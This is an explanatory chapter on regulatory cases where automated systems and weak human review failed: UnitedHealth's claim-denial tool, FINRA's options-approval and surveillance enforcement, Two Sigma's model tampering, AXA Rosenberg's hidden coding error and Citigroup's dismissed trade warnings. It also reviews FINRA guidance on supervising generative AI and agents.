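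The wording of the contracts also allowed this lawsuit to continue. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), issued in February, Judge John Tunheim let the plaintiffs pursue only breach of contract and the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs could sue over whether the company had kept to that. Their other claims under state law failed because federal Medicare law overrode them. These patients can rely on the contract's promise that clinicians will decide, where they might otherwise have relied on a state law requiring it.

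UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the tool had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, as recorded in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). In March 2026 she ordered the company to produce much more. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers documents on:

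- how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement
- the savings that UnitedHealth expected when it bought naviHealth
- the performance evaluation, pay and discipline of medical directors and of the coordinators who recommend care
- the oversight of the tool by UnitedHealth's internal AI review board.

UnitedHealth did not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. The judge evidently considered the reviewers' incentives more relevant than the software's inner workings for establishing whether people really made the decisions. A firm that relies on human review should expect a court to ask for its bonus plans.

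The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't prove it. Post-acute care includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says under oath that naviHealth does not use nH Predict, so some of the increase may have another cause. A higher refusal rate also doesn't by itself show that the refusals were wrong.

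The case was still at the evidence stage in August 2026. In the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the customers said one measure of their loss was how much they had overpaid for their insurance. Under this theory, if a plan costs $100 a month with real decisions by doctors and would be worth only $95 without them, each customer has lost $60 a year, including those who never made a claim. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence based on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator.

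### How to read a reversal rate

The UnitedHealth complaint alleges that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed, and the plaintiffs present this as the tool's error rate. But they also allege that only about 0.2% of customers appeal. At that rate, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, which would not show whether the other 9,980 refusals were correct.

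People who appeal are more likely than others to have a strong case, a helpful doctor or a large bill, so the reversal rate may greatly exaggerate the share of all refusals that were wrong. A reversal may also depend on medical records that the first reviewer never received. In that case the refusal may have been reasonable at the time, although the process failed to get the reviewer the records.

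The rate can also understate the problem. After van Terheyden's first appeal, Cigna's statistics would presumably have counted his refusal as upheld. Many patients with equally good cases may pay a bill of a few hundred dollars instead of appealing. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

A congressional committee faced the same difficulty in 2023. ProPublica reported that its chair noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. If those figures were "at all illustrative" of Cigna's commercial plans, she suggested, PxDx might be leaving patients to pay for care that Cigna should cover. The figures may not be illustrative, because they concern approval before treatment, while PxDx handles smaller bills afterward.

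Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 50 patients appeal and 40 win. The reversal rate is 80%, but the error rate across all 1,000 refusals could be from 4%, if none of the 950 unappealed refusals were wrong, to 99%, if all of them were.

The insurer can narrow this range by having doctors fully review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If they examine 200 and find 30 wrong, the error rate in that group is about 15%, give or take 5 percentage points. That implies roughly 140 wrong refusals on top of the 40 overturned on appeal, or about 180 in 1,000. The insurer should also separate the 40 successful appeals into those with new evidence and those in which a second doctor reached a different conclusion using the same file. If 25 involved new evidence, the other 15 are the ones to take back to the original reviewers.

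## Robinhood, 2021, and later FINRA cases: software that approved customers for options trading

Software at the online broker Robinhood approved customers for options trading when they should not have had access to it. Unlike a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim, these customers had no reason to complain, because they got what they had asked for. The firm could therefore find the errors only by looking for them.

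FINRA, which regulates brokers, settled with Robinhood in June 2021 and has since fined at least four other brokers over similar systems for approving customers to trade options. In 2026 it also fined brokers whose employees did not properly review trades that software had flagged as suspicious.

### Why a broker must approve each options customer

An option is a contract that gives its buyer the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a share costs $50, and the right to buy it for $50 at any time in the next month costs $2. A customer with $5,000 can buy either 100 shares or options on 2,500 shares. If the price rises to $55, the shares gain $500 and the options gain $7,500. If the price is still $50 at the end of the month, the shareholder has lost nothing and the options buyer has lost all $5,000.

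Selling options can lead to larger losses. Someone who sells the same right on 100 shares without owning them receives $200. If the price jumps to $90, the seller has to buy the shares for $9,000 and hand them over for $5,000, a net loss of $3,800, and the loss grows if the price rises further. A *spread* combines buying one option with selling another. This usually limits the loss, but the customer has to understand both contracts to know when the limit might fail. Many brokers therefore approve customers for different levels of options trading, with stricter criteria for riskier strategies.

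Under FINRA's Rule 2360, a broker must investigate whether options are appropriate for a customer before letting her trade them. A principal, a registered person at the firm qualified to supervise its business, must approve the account. FINRA reminded brokers in *Regulatory Notice 21-15* that both requirements apply even to self-directed customers, who choose trades without advice.

The general supervision rule, Rule 3110, applies to everything a broker does. It requires a "reasonably designed" supervisory system, written procedures, a principal in charge of each type of business and written evidence of reviews. One bad approval does not by itself break the rule, but FINRA can punish a firm for a poorly designed system without proving that any customer lost money.

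A firm can also break the rule by relying on people alone. In August 2025, FINRA ordered PFS Investments to repay customers $710,738.55, plus interest, because it had relied on its representatives and the customers themselves to notice when a discount on mutual funds was due. According to FINRA (2025), the firm had no automated surveillance to flag discounts they missed.

### Robinhood's approval bots

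Robinhood began offering options in December 2017 and left the approvals to algorithms known inside the firm as "option account approval bots". In its announcement of the settlement, FINRA says principals exercised only limited oversight of the bots, which often approved customers based on "inconsistent or illogical information". Robinhood gave options access to thousands of customers who did not meet its own criteria or whose accounts contained red flags. The firm neither admitted nor denied the charges.

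Even a simple automated check should reject a customer who does not meet the firm's written criteria, so an approval suggests that the software did not apply the criteria correctly. Red flags are harder to program for. In an update on a wider investigation of options approvals, FINRA (2022) cited a 21-year-old who claims ten years of options trading and a 20-year-old student who claims an annual income of $300,000.

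Suppose a broker requires three years of experience and an income of $50,000. A 20-year-old student who claims ten years and $300,000 passes both tests, because the software compares each answer only with a minimum. A principal who read the whole form would probably see the problem at once. Software can find it only if somebody has written a rule that compares experience with age and income with occupation. If such forms were common, principals who reviewed even a small random sample of approvals would have discovered that this rule was missing.

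FINRA does not seem to object to automation itself, even though its rules require a principal's approval. In its 2022 update, FINRA notes that some firms rely "almost exclusively on automated reviews", and asks whether they periodically test those systems for red flags in customers' answers. The update creates no new requirements, but it suggests that a principal can supervise the approval system without reading every application, as long as she knows what the system checks and how often it is wrong.

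### How much of the $70 million concerned options

Robinhood paid a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in restitution, which FINRA called its largest financial penalty ever. News reports often give only the total, roughly $70 million. The approval bots were one of several problems the penalty covered.

Robinhood had also given millions of customers false or misleading information, including about how much cash they had and whether they could trade with borrowed money. One customer who took his own life in June 2020 had seen an inaccurate negative cash balance, and FINRA discussed his death under this finding rather than the one on approvals. Another finding concerned outages, including one on 2 and 3 March 2020 that locked customers out of their accounts while markets were unusually volatile. Robinhood did not use its business continuity plan because the plan covered only events at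 its physical location. The firm also failed to report tens of thousands of customer complaints.

FINRA did not divide the fine among these findings in its announcement, but it attributed more than $7 million of the $12.6 million in restitution to misleading statements and more than $5 million to outages. Those amounts make up nearly all of the restitution, so customers whom the bots wrongly approved apparently received little or nothing for that reason alone. Their losses would have been difficult to calculate, since a customer who should never have had access may still have made money.

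The later settlements give a better idea of how much FINRA fines firms for a bad approval system. In 2024 TD Ameritrade paid $600,000 over a mainly automated system that for about three years had approved some customers despite red flags, according to ThinkAdvisor's *TD Ameritrade Hit With $600K FINRA Fine Over Options Trading Approvals* (2024). That may be less than a large broker would pay people to review applications.

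### Webull's programming errors and Fidelity's repairs

Webull, another online broker, paid $3 million in 2023 in a case that also involved other conduct. FINRA found that the firm had approved more than 2,500 customers under the age of 21 to trade spreads, although its criteria required at least three years of options trading experience. People generally cannot open their own brokerage account before they turn 18, so hardly any of these customers could have had that experience. Webull knew their ages and could have caught nearly all of them with a simple automated age check.

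Programming errors also led Webull to approve 9,000 accounts whose owners had truthfully answered that they had no investment experience. The firm needed someone to compare the approvals with its written criteria, which is simple because it requires no judgement about the customer. Better questions or more honest customers would not have prevented these errors.

Massachusetts alleged in October 2023 that Fidelity had been "rubber-stamping" customers' applications, according to InvestmentNews' *Massachusetts, Finra fine Fidelity $1.65 million, alleging lax standards for options trading* (2023). The state fined Fidelity $750,000, so FINRA's share of the $1.65 million total was about $900,000.

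Fidelity began improving its system in February 2021, before Robinhood settled. FX News Group's *FINRA fines Fidelity Brokerage for flaws in approving customers to trade options* lists an automated check of claimed experience against age, a limit on how often customers could apply, and stricter verification when customers made material changes to their answers. At least the first is a change to the software. A better automatic check may be a more reliable remedy for "rubber-stamping" than asking the same employees to try harder.

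### Interactive Brokers and the customers who changed their answers

Fidelity's last two changes address refused customers who apply again with better answers, a problem that no check on a single application can solve. FINRA fined Interactive Brokers $650,000 for failing to guard against this, in a settlement dated 21 August 2025. The firm did not admit or deny the findings. FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $650k fine on Interactive Brokers* reports that they cover November 2019 to December 2024.

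At Interactive Brokers, self-directed customers who wanted to trade options filled in an account profile. Software decided most applications, though employees reviewed certain ones by hand. Customers who did not qualify saw an error message that at first listed the criteria they had to meet. The firm later removed the criteria, but the message sometimes still named the category the customer had failed. Rejected customers could change their profiles as often as they liked.

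The firm kept every version of each customer's profile and made customers affirm that their answers were accurate, but it did not compare the latest version with earlier ones. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Supervisory Failures on Options Approvals*, which doesn't name the firm but matches this case in the fine and findings, says the system automatically approved hundreds of customers whose claimed options experience had grown by more than two years within twelve months. One customer was approved even though his answers ranged from one year of experience to more than ten.

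The software did not compare the increase in a customer's claimed experience with the time between her answers. If she claims one year of experience in March and five in April, the software should detect that her claimed experience grew by four years in one month. It should neither approve nor refuse her automatically, because she may have an innocent explanation, such as having forgotten an old account at another broker. A reviewer could ask her for a statement from that account. But the reviewer has to see both answers, because the April form alone would not reveal the discrepancy, and an approval based on it would be human review in name only.

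Telling an options applicant why she was refused, as the error message did, can prompt her to change her answer. She reports her own experience, so if she learns that she needs three years, she can type "3". Lenders mostly avoid this problem because they usually get payment history from a credit agency, so a borrower can't rewrite hers after reading an adverse action notice. A broker can still explain a refusal if it treats any later change to the failed answer as a reason for review.

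Interactive Brokers also kept no record of which customers had seen an error message, or when. Suppose its software refuses 1,000 customers in a month, and 400 of them change an answer the same day and get approved. Without a record of the refusals, a supervisor would see 400 ordinary approvals and not know that 40% of refused customers had got around the criteria. The firm has since begun to record all refusals. Earnest's records had a similar gap because its underwriters overrode the scoring model without logging it.

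FINRA's rules require the broker to investigate whether options are appropriate for the customer, and a firm that accepts any answer has not investigated. The broker might object that these customers are adults who lied about themselves and should bear the consequences. That argument would help somewhat if a customer sued the firm over her losses, but it is a weaker defence against FINRA. Brokers also earn money when customers trade options, which gives them a reason not to check the answers too carefully.

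FINRA's wider investigation began in August 2021 and ended in August 2025 with four enforcement cases, including this one. The questions in its 2022 update, together with what went wrong at Webull and Interactive Brokers, suggest the following checks:

| What to compare | What it would catch |
|---|---|
| Claimed experience and age | A 21-year-old who claims ten years of options trading |
| Claimed income and occupation | A student who claims to earn $300,000 |
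| New answers and earlier answers | Experience that grows by several years within months |
| A refused application and the next one | A customer who changes only the answer that failed |
| Approvals and the written criteria | Customers whom the software approved through a programming error |

The update also includes questions about whether firms impose a waiting period after a refusal and whether people review repeat applications that software would otherwise decide. A waiting period takes little staff time and discourages customers from guessing which answers will get them approved, although a customer who waits can still lie. Manual review takes more staff time but applies only to customers who have already been refused, so reviewers work on the applications where errors are most likely.

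### Canaccord Genuity's unread reports

Brokers also use software to search customers' orders for patterns that suggest market manipulation. The software lists these patterns in reports or alerts. Employees decide which ones to close and which to escalate to a senior officer, so even good software doesn't protect anyone if employees don't read its reports.

FINRA (2026) found that between October 2016 and May 2022, employees at the broker Canaccord Genuity left more than three quarters of the firm's daily trade surveillance reports unreviewed for at least a year. They left more than a quarter unreviewed for at least three years, and some for over five. Canaccord agreed to pay a $20 million fine in a settlement of 6 March 2026, without admitting or denying the findings. The fine also covers violations in how the firm executed customers' orders and sold unregistered securities.

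The firm could have found the backlog easily, because most of the reports were on electronic platforms that recorded whether and when somebody had reviewed them. For over four years, neither the head of the trading compliance group nor the anti-money-laundering officer looked at those records. The low number of escalations was another sign of the backlog. The firm did a great deal of risky trading in low-priced shares, but the group escalated only two cases in 2017, one in 2018, four in 2019 and 13 in 2020.

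A low number of escalations could mean that customers were behaving well or that employees weren't reviewing alerts carefully. Suppose software produces 20 alerts on each of 250 trading days, or 5,000 a year, and employees escalate four. A supervisor could find out which explanation is right by checking how many of the other 4,996 alerts anybody opened, and then rereading a few dozen of the opened ones. An alert with no opening time got even less attention than the claims at Cigna, where someone pressed a button after an average of 1.2 seconds per claim.

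FINRA also suspended two supervisors from acting as principals, one for nine months and the other for twelve, in June 2025 settlements in which they did not admit the findings. FINRA (2025) does not name their firm, but it appears to be Canaccord, because the case numbers begin with the same digits and the 20 escalations over four years match. One of the supervisors headed a trading compliance group. He assigned reports to its members without writing the assignments down, and the firm eventually lost track of who was supposed to review what. When an employee admitted falling behind on two types of report, he assumed the problem was limited to those two types and the previous month. He did not check the system's records, which would have shown whether he was right.

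The group was supposed to escalate suspicious trades to the other supervisor. FINRA found that the lack of escalations should have alerted her that the reviews were not happening. She also failed to ensure that the reviewers had the training or experience for the job. A senior officer who relies on escalations is therefore responsible for noticing when there are none. Earnest's compliance officer might similarly have noticed that the fair-lending certificates were missing.

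When FINRA asked Canaccord for proof of its reviews, a compliance officer falsified some. The firm had already learned that she was putting a principal's electronic signature on regulatory filings and making certifications she knew were false, but it did not change her duties, which included answering regulators' requests. A firm that wants to know whether its employees review alerts should take the evidence directly from the software's log, because a signature or spreadsheet from the reviewers is only their own account.

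### TradingBlock and the alerts that never appeared

TradingBlock, a much smaller broker, had problems with both its software and its reviewers. It paid $210,000 in a settlement of 5 June 2026, again without admitting or denying the findings. FINRA (2026) found that the firm's surveillance software was badly set up to detect *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel.

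A trader who wants to sell an option might place large orders to buy it at $1.00 to make demand appear strong. Another trader then bids $1.10, and the first trader sells to him and cancels the buy orders. TradingBlock's software raised an alert for this tactic, called spoofing, only if the cancellation came within seconds of the real trade. That limit may suit a busy market, where a fake order left open for longer could easily get filled. But orders for rarely traded options can stay open for minutes without being filled, so a spoofer can wait longer to cancel. The firm therefore missed spoofing by one of its customers.

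Better reviewers could not have solved this. If 90 of every 100 spoofing attempts in such options involve a delay of several minutes, the software flags at most ten, and reviewers never see the rest. Whoever chose the time limit therefore affected the result more than the people reading the alerts. For this reason, Rule 3110 requires someone to check whether the settings suit the firm's business, as well as whether employees have dealt with the alerts.

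TradingBlock's employees did not handle the alerts properly either. The firm's procedures required reviewers to write a comment explaining the outcome of each alert, but they routinely closed alerts with a generic comment pre-filled by the system. Some reviewers may have examined the trades first, but an identical comment on every file cannot show which trades they examined, and a pre-filled box makes it easier to skip the examination. The firm could have left the box empty and asked for one fact about the trade, such as who was on the other side of it.

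Even a careful reviewer needs information in a usable form. At Odeon Capital Group, supervisors looked for prearranged trades in a daily email that listed hundreds of rows and could not be sorted or filtered. FINRA found that the firm had failed to monitor at least 138 potentially manipulative trades. Software should pick out matching trades from lists that long, and a person should then decide whether there is an innocent explanation.

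Employees can also rely too much on the absence of an alert. Merrill Lynch paid $225,000 in June 2026 after failing to report thousands of complaints that customers had written in surveys. Its software searched the surveys for words from a list developed for consumer banking products and marked the matches as potential complaints. According to FINRA, staff often failed to recognise complaints that the software had not marked, partly because their instructions were clearer for marked surveys. This resembles automation bias, although the instructions may explain much of it. Merrill Lynch eventually found the problem itself by going back through the surveys.

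Stash Capital, which paid $450,000 in March 2026, used software to check the identities of new customers. When the software labelled applications as rejected or indeterminate, the firm ran more automated checks that did not address the specific reason for the original result, then approved many of them. If the first check flags a possible stolen identity, confirming that the address exists does not rule out identity theft. A human reviewer who checked only the address would make the same mistake.

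### Generative AI and agents under the same rule

FINRA has not written a separate supervision rule for AI. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, FINRA treats its rules as technology-neutral in its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025, so Rule 3110 applies to generative AI as it did to the approval bots. FINRA presents the report as a resource for firms' compliance programmes, not as a set of new obligations.

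The report is more specific than the previous year's edition about how to monitor generative AI. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and human-in-the-loop review with regular checks for errors and bias. Suppose a broker uses a language model to assess options applications, and the approval rate for customers under 21 rises from 2% to 9% after an update. If the broker has recorded when it used each version, it can recheck the approvals made since the update without having to guess which ones those are.

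Summaries differ on how firm the expectations are for brokers that use generative AI in their own supervision, for example to review alerts. FindKnowDo writes that these brokers' procedures "must" consider the model's reliability and accuracy, but the passage DLA Piper (2025) quotes from the report uses "may". DLA Piper reads the report as expecting some human oversight, modified quality-control testing, or both. A broker that chose only testing would still have to show that its supervisory system was reasonably designed, and Canaccord's experience suggests that this includes checking that the work gets done.

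AI agents are a new topic in the report. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes them as systems that can plan and act without predefined rules, and lists the possibility that they act without human validation and approval as one risk. It also says they lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less transparent and predictable than traditional supervision is designed for. An approval bot applies the same criteria to every applicant, so a principal can read them and look for gaps. An agent might ask one customer for proof of experience and accept another's word, and the principal would have to find the difference in the agent's logs and results.

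The cases above involve older kinds of software, and it is unclear whether FINRA has yet brought a case over generative AI or an AI agent. It would not need a new rule to do so, since it fined Interactive Brokers under its ordinary rules on options, supervision and record-keeping.

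## Two Sigma, 2025: trading models that staff could change without approval

In January 2025, the hedge fund manager Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million because it had known for more than four years that employees could change some of its trading models without approval. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment advisers, one researcher had changed more than a dozen models, and some clients' funds lost about $165 million. The settings at Two Sigma were in the software that determined what to buy and sell, whereas TradingBlock had missed spoofing because of a badly chosen setting in its surveillance software.

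Two Sigma settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The researcher, Jian Wu, denies responsibility for the losses, and the charges against him have not been proven.

### From data to trades

Two Sigma's researchers build models that forecast the prices of shares and other investments. The firm relies on these forecasts to decide what its funds buy and sell. It approves each model before release.

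A model's forecasts depend on its code and on its *parameters*, numbers that control, for example, how much weight it gives to last week's prices. Two Sigma kept the parameters of some models in a database to which many employees had unfettered access (ThinkAdvisor, *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors*, 2025). A researcher could therefore change the forecasts of these models after the firm had approved them, without changing the code.

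### What the researcher allegedly changed

The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) announced a lawsuit against Wu, alleging that he secretly manipulated at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu had told Two Sigma that these models produced unique forecasts, but the SEC alleges that his changes made them effectively copy the forecasts of the firm's other models.

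Copying a successful model mainly increases a fund's bet on the same forecast, even though the copy looks successful too. Suppose a fund uses four models, and the trades based on each typically gain or lose $10 million in a year. If the models' results are independent, gains on one partly offset losses on another, and the whole fund typically gains or loses about $20 million (the square root of four, times $10 million). If three of the models copy the fourth, the fund typically gains or loses $40 million. Managers who assumed the four models were independent would therefore estimate the fund's risk at half its actual level.

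The SEC says the changes caused Two Sigma to trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies. Some funds made more than they would have otherwise, but others lost. Two Sigma voluntarily repaid the losing funds and accounts $165 million.

Wu had a strong incentive to make his models look good. By his own account, Two Sigma paid him $4.2 million for 2020, $2.8 million for 2021 and $23 million for 2022. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, attributes his 2022 pay to the manipulation. It alleges that he also tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. When the firm discovered the changes, he allegedly made more to hide the earlier ones.

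Wu's defence overlaps with the SEC's case against his former employer. In a December 2023 court filing, he blamed the losses on Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls and reckless investments decisions", and said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. If they did, it may be harder to show that he knew his changes were unauthorised. But a practice of making small adjustments would not explain why he allegedly presented copied forecasts as original.

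The indictment charges Wu with securities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. He was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges in September 2025. The SEC is separately seeking repayment of his gains, a penalty and an order barring him from the investment advice business. News reports up to early December 2026 mention no arrest, plea or judgment in either case.

### Four years to act on a warning

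Two Sigma employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, more than two and a half years before Wu allegedly made his first change, but the firm did not fix it until August 2023. Sanjay Wadhwa, then the acting head of SEC enforcement, said that "doing nothing for years is not the answer," according to Investment Executive.

It is unclear why the firm waited. In March 2023 it said in a regulatory filing that a dispute between its founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel, was affecting research and engineering projects. Wu blames the dispute for the weak controls, but the filing came four years after the earlier warning and does not mention the database. A simpler explanation is that nothing had visibly gone wrong yet, and restricting researchers' access would have slowed their work.

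Two Sigma had reason to close the gap even if it did not expect anyone to cheat, because an honest researcher with the same access could have typed 0.5 instead of 0.05 by mistake.

### A breach without intent

The SEC did not have to show that Two Sigma meant to harm anyone. *SEC Interpretation Offers Clarification on an Investment Adviser's Duties* (Williams and Lamb, 2019) explains that the SEC treats an adviser's fiduciary duties of loyalty and care as distinct. Loyalty concerns conflicts of interest. Two Sigma's problem mainly concerned the duty of care, because it left a known weakness in the models it used to invest clients' money.

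The SEC enforces this duty partly through section 206(2) of the Investment Advisers Act, which prohibits conduct that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on clients. Negligence is enough to violate the section, despite the word "fraud." The compliance rule, Rule 206(4)-7, also requires an adviser to adopt and implement written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Act. The SEC treats inadequate policies as a violation on their own, so in principle it could have charged Two Sigma in 2020, before any client had lost money.

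SEC orders often call such violations "wilful", which here means only that the firm knew what it was doing, even if it did not know that it was breaking a rule.

The SEC also found that Two Sigma had failed to supervise Wu. Eight months later, the SEC sued Wu for deceiving the firm. The two cases are consistent because a firm can be the victim of an employee's fraud and still owe its clients controls that would have made the fraud difficult.

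The $90 million also covered an unrelated violation of the SEC's rule protecting whistleblowers. Two Sigma had required departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with a government agency.

### Why checking the trades would not have been enough

If a Two Sigma employee had approved every order before it went to the market, the employee would still have lacked the information to detect the fault. An order to buy 20,000 shares in an oil company, for example, would have looked normal whether the forecast behind it was original or copied. The employee could have checked whether the price was sensible and the order was within the fund's limits, and the order could easily have passed both checks. This would have been human-in-the-loop trading, but the review would have been nominal.

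Someone who monitored the portfolio as a whole would have had a better chance. If four supposedly different models keep recommending the same oil company's stock week after week, their forecasts are probably not independent. A supervisor can check by calculating the correlation between the models' forecasts, which is close to 0 for unrelated forecasts and 1 for perfect copies. If a model's correlation with the others was 0.1 when the firm approved it and is 0.9 now, the increase needs an explanation. The market may have changed, or somebody may have changed the model.

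### AXA Rosenberg and the hidden coding error

In *AXA Rosenberg* (2011), the SEC brought what it calls the first enforcement actions to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model. Two programmers had made a mistake, rather than tampering with the model, and a senior manager concealed the error after a colleague found it.

AXA Rosenberg's model made investment decisions largely without human interaction. One part estimated the risks of each investment, and another, the Optimizer, balanced those risks against expected returns. The Optimizer received some risk figures as percentages and others as decimals, and was supposed to convert them, but from April 2007 it failed to do so. For example, if a share's own risk and its industry's risk are both 20% but arrive as 20 and 0.20, software that skips the conversion treats the industry risk as a hundred times smaller. It may then buy far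 too many shares in one industry, the problem clients complained about.

The company ran simulations before releasing the new version, but nobody independently checked the programmers' code, according to the SEC's *Corrected Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011). An employee discovered the error in June 2009 while testing the next version and argued for fixing it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the company's co-founder and chairman, told him and his colleagues to keep quiet and wait for the next release, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011) against Rosenberg. The company and Rosenberg settled without admitting or denying the findings.

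AXA Rosenberg's written rules required staff to report any control failure that caused a loss of $25,000, or could cause one of $100,000, to the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel. The employee asked whether he should tell the chief investment officer, and Rosenberg said no. A London team testing the model because of clients' complaints came close to finding the error on its own, and colleagues admitted the error to the team in September. That month the investment committee approved a change that fixed the error for US portfolios. Some committee members did not know about the error, so they could not ask how much it had cost clients or whether to tell them. The chief executive learned of the error in November, and clients learned of it the following April.

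| | AXA Rosenberg | Two Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Fault began | April 2007 | November 2021 |
| Staff identified the problem | June 2009 | By March 2019 |
| Firm fixed it | September to November 2009 | August 2023 |
| Client losses | $216.8 million | About $165 million |
| Firm's penalty | $25 million | $90 million |

The error went undetected for about 26 months and continued for another three to five months after it was found. If the losses had accumulated evenly, the delay after discovery would account for a tenth to a sixth of them. The SEC objected most strongly to the concealment, but an independent check of the code in 2007 might have prevented nearly all of the clients' losses. At Two Sigma, the warning came before the losses, so a prompt response could have prevented all of them.

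The SEC fined Rosenberg $2.5 million and barred him from the industry. It charged him under sections 206(1) and 206(2) of the Advisers Act. Unlike section 206(2), section 206(1) requires proof of intent or recklessness. AXA Rosenberg had to let employees report violations anonymously to a compliance committee, which would have allowed the employee who found the error to report it without going through his chairman. An independent consultant also had to review how the company reported errors and kept old versions of its code.

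### Controls on changes to a model

The compliance rule leaves each adviser to design its own controls. The approach below is an inference from the two cases, and a small firm could reasonably use a simpler one.

The person who writes a change should not be able to put it into live use. Someone else should approve it, and must understand the model well enough to reject it. The approver should also choose the test data, since Wu allegedly misled the firm partly through his choice of data. These checks slow researchers down, which matters when markets move quickly. For urgent changes, a firm could let two people make the change together and have a third review it the next day.

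A log should record the old and new values for each change, when and why it was made, and who made and approved it. Researchers should not be able to edit the log. Such a log would help settle whether changes like Wu's were as common as he says. Old versions of the code and parameters also help a firm work out what it owes clients. AXA Rosenberg's consultants had to estimate the effect of the error month by month on 608 client portfolios.

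Approval and logging both fail if someone finds another way into the database, so the firm should also compare the parameters in live use with the approved ones. Suppose it has 200 models with 50 parameters each. Software can compare all 10,000 values every night. If 12 differ and 11 match approved changes, an employee has one discrepancy to investigate in the morning. Wu's alleged changes went on for 21 months, but this check could have exposed the first one within a day. It requires a complete list of live models, like the inventory Earnest must keep, and a copy of the approved values that researchers cannot alter. Some models update their own parameters as new data arrives, so for those the firm would have to approve a range. The employee should also think before restoring an old value, because that can itself trigger large trades. (Halting orders already on their way to the market needs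 a separate control.)

Every reported weakness needs a deadline and someone responsible for fixing it. If Two Sigma had allowed 90 days from March 2019, the fix would have been due in June 2019, about 29 months before Wu allegedly began. Some fixes take longer than 90 days, and managers under pressure will be tempted to keep extending the deadline, so extensions should require a temporary safeguard and approval from someone outside the team that runs the model. For example, Two Sigma could have removed access from everyone who did not need it while its engineers worked on the fix.

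## Citigroup, 2022: a trader who could dismiss the warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's software raised 711 warnings, and the trader dismissed all those that traders were able to dismiss. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and it lost $48 million. The trader's screen showed the information needed to notice the error, whereas a person approving each trade at Two Sigma would have lacked the information to notice the altered models.

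Two UK regulators fined Citigroup in May 2024. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) concerns market conduct. The other *Final Notice* (2024) is from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms. Citigroup settled both cases, so no tribunal has tested the findings.

### From $58 million to $444 billion

A client's trade in index futures had left the bank exposed to a fall in share prices, and the trader wanted to offset part of that risk by selling a basket of European shares. The order form had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million, the intended dollar value, into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket was thousands of times too large.

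The trader did check the size. The field they looked at multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the software used −1 as the price because a data feed was down. The field showed −58,000,000, which was close enough to what the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value. An empty field or an error message would have been much safer than a plausible wrong number.

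| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by automatic limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Passed to the execution system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for execution | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade at cancellation | 42 | $24.6 billion |
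| Sold before cancellation | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The execution algorithm split each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. The bank sold less than 1% of the $189 billion in about 14 minutes, so this slow schedule probably limited the damage more than any person did. Even so, the sales coincided with a fall of just over 4% in an index of European shares outside the UK.

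### 711 warnings and 18 visible lines

A *hard limit* stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. A *soft limit* produces a warning that the trader can dismiss. Citigroup's order system listed warnings about both kinds of limit in a single pop-up window, which showed 18 of the 711 lines at a time. Of these lines, 65 concerned hard limits and 646 concerned soft limits. Reading them all would have taken 40 screens.

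The window had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader could click either without scrolling. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings". The system blocked the orders that had broken a hard limit, and the rest went ahead.

The most useful warning was at the very bottom of the list. It concerned the basket as a whole, which had exceeded a soft limit of $100 million. Because of the missing data, the warning showed only that the basket's value "cannot be found".

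A second window then showed the number of remaining orders and their total value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The long list probably doesn't fully explain the mistake, because the second window was short and correctly showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

Habit may partly explain why the trader dismissed the warnings. In November 2020, another trader in the same business had closed a pop-up that turned out to matter. That trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. If a trader sends 20 baskets a day and 15 of them trigger a pop-up, the trader dismisses about 3,750 pop-ups a year, nearly all of them harmlessly. In August 2020, the bank's internal auditors had found that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft limits were appropriate. Citigroup therefore had no good way to learn which overrides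 were mistakes, as was the case with Earnest and its underwriters.

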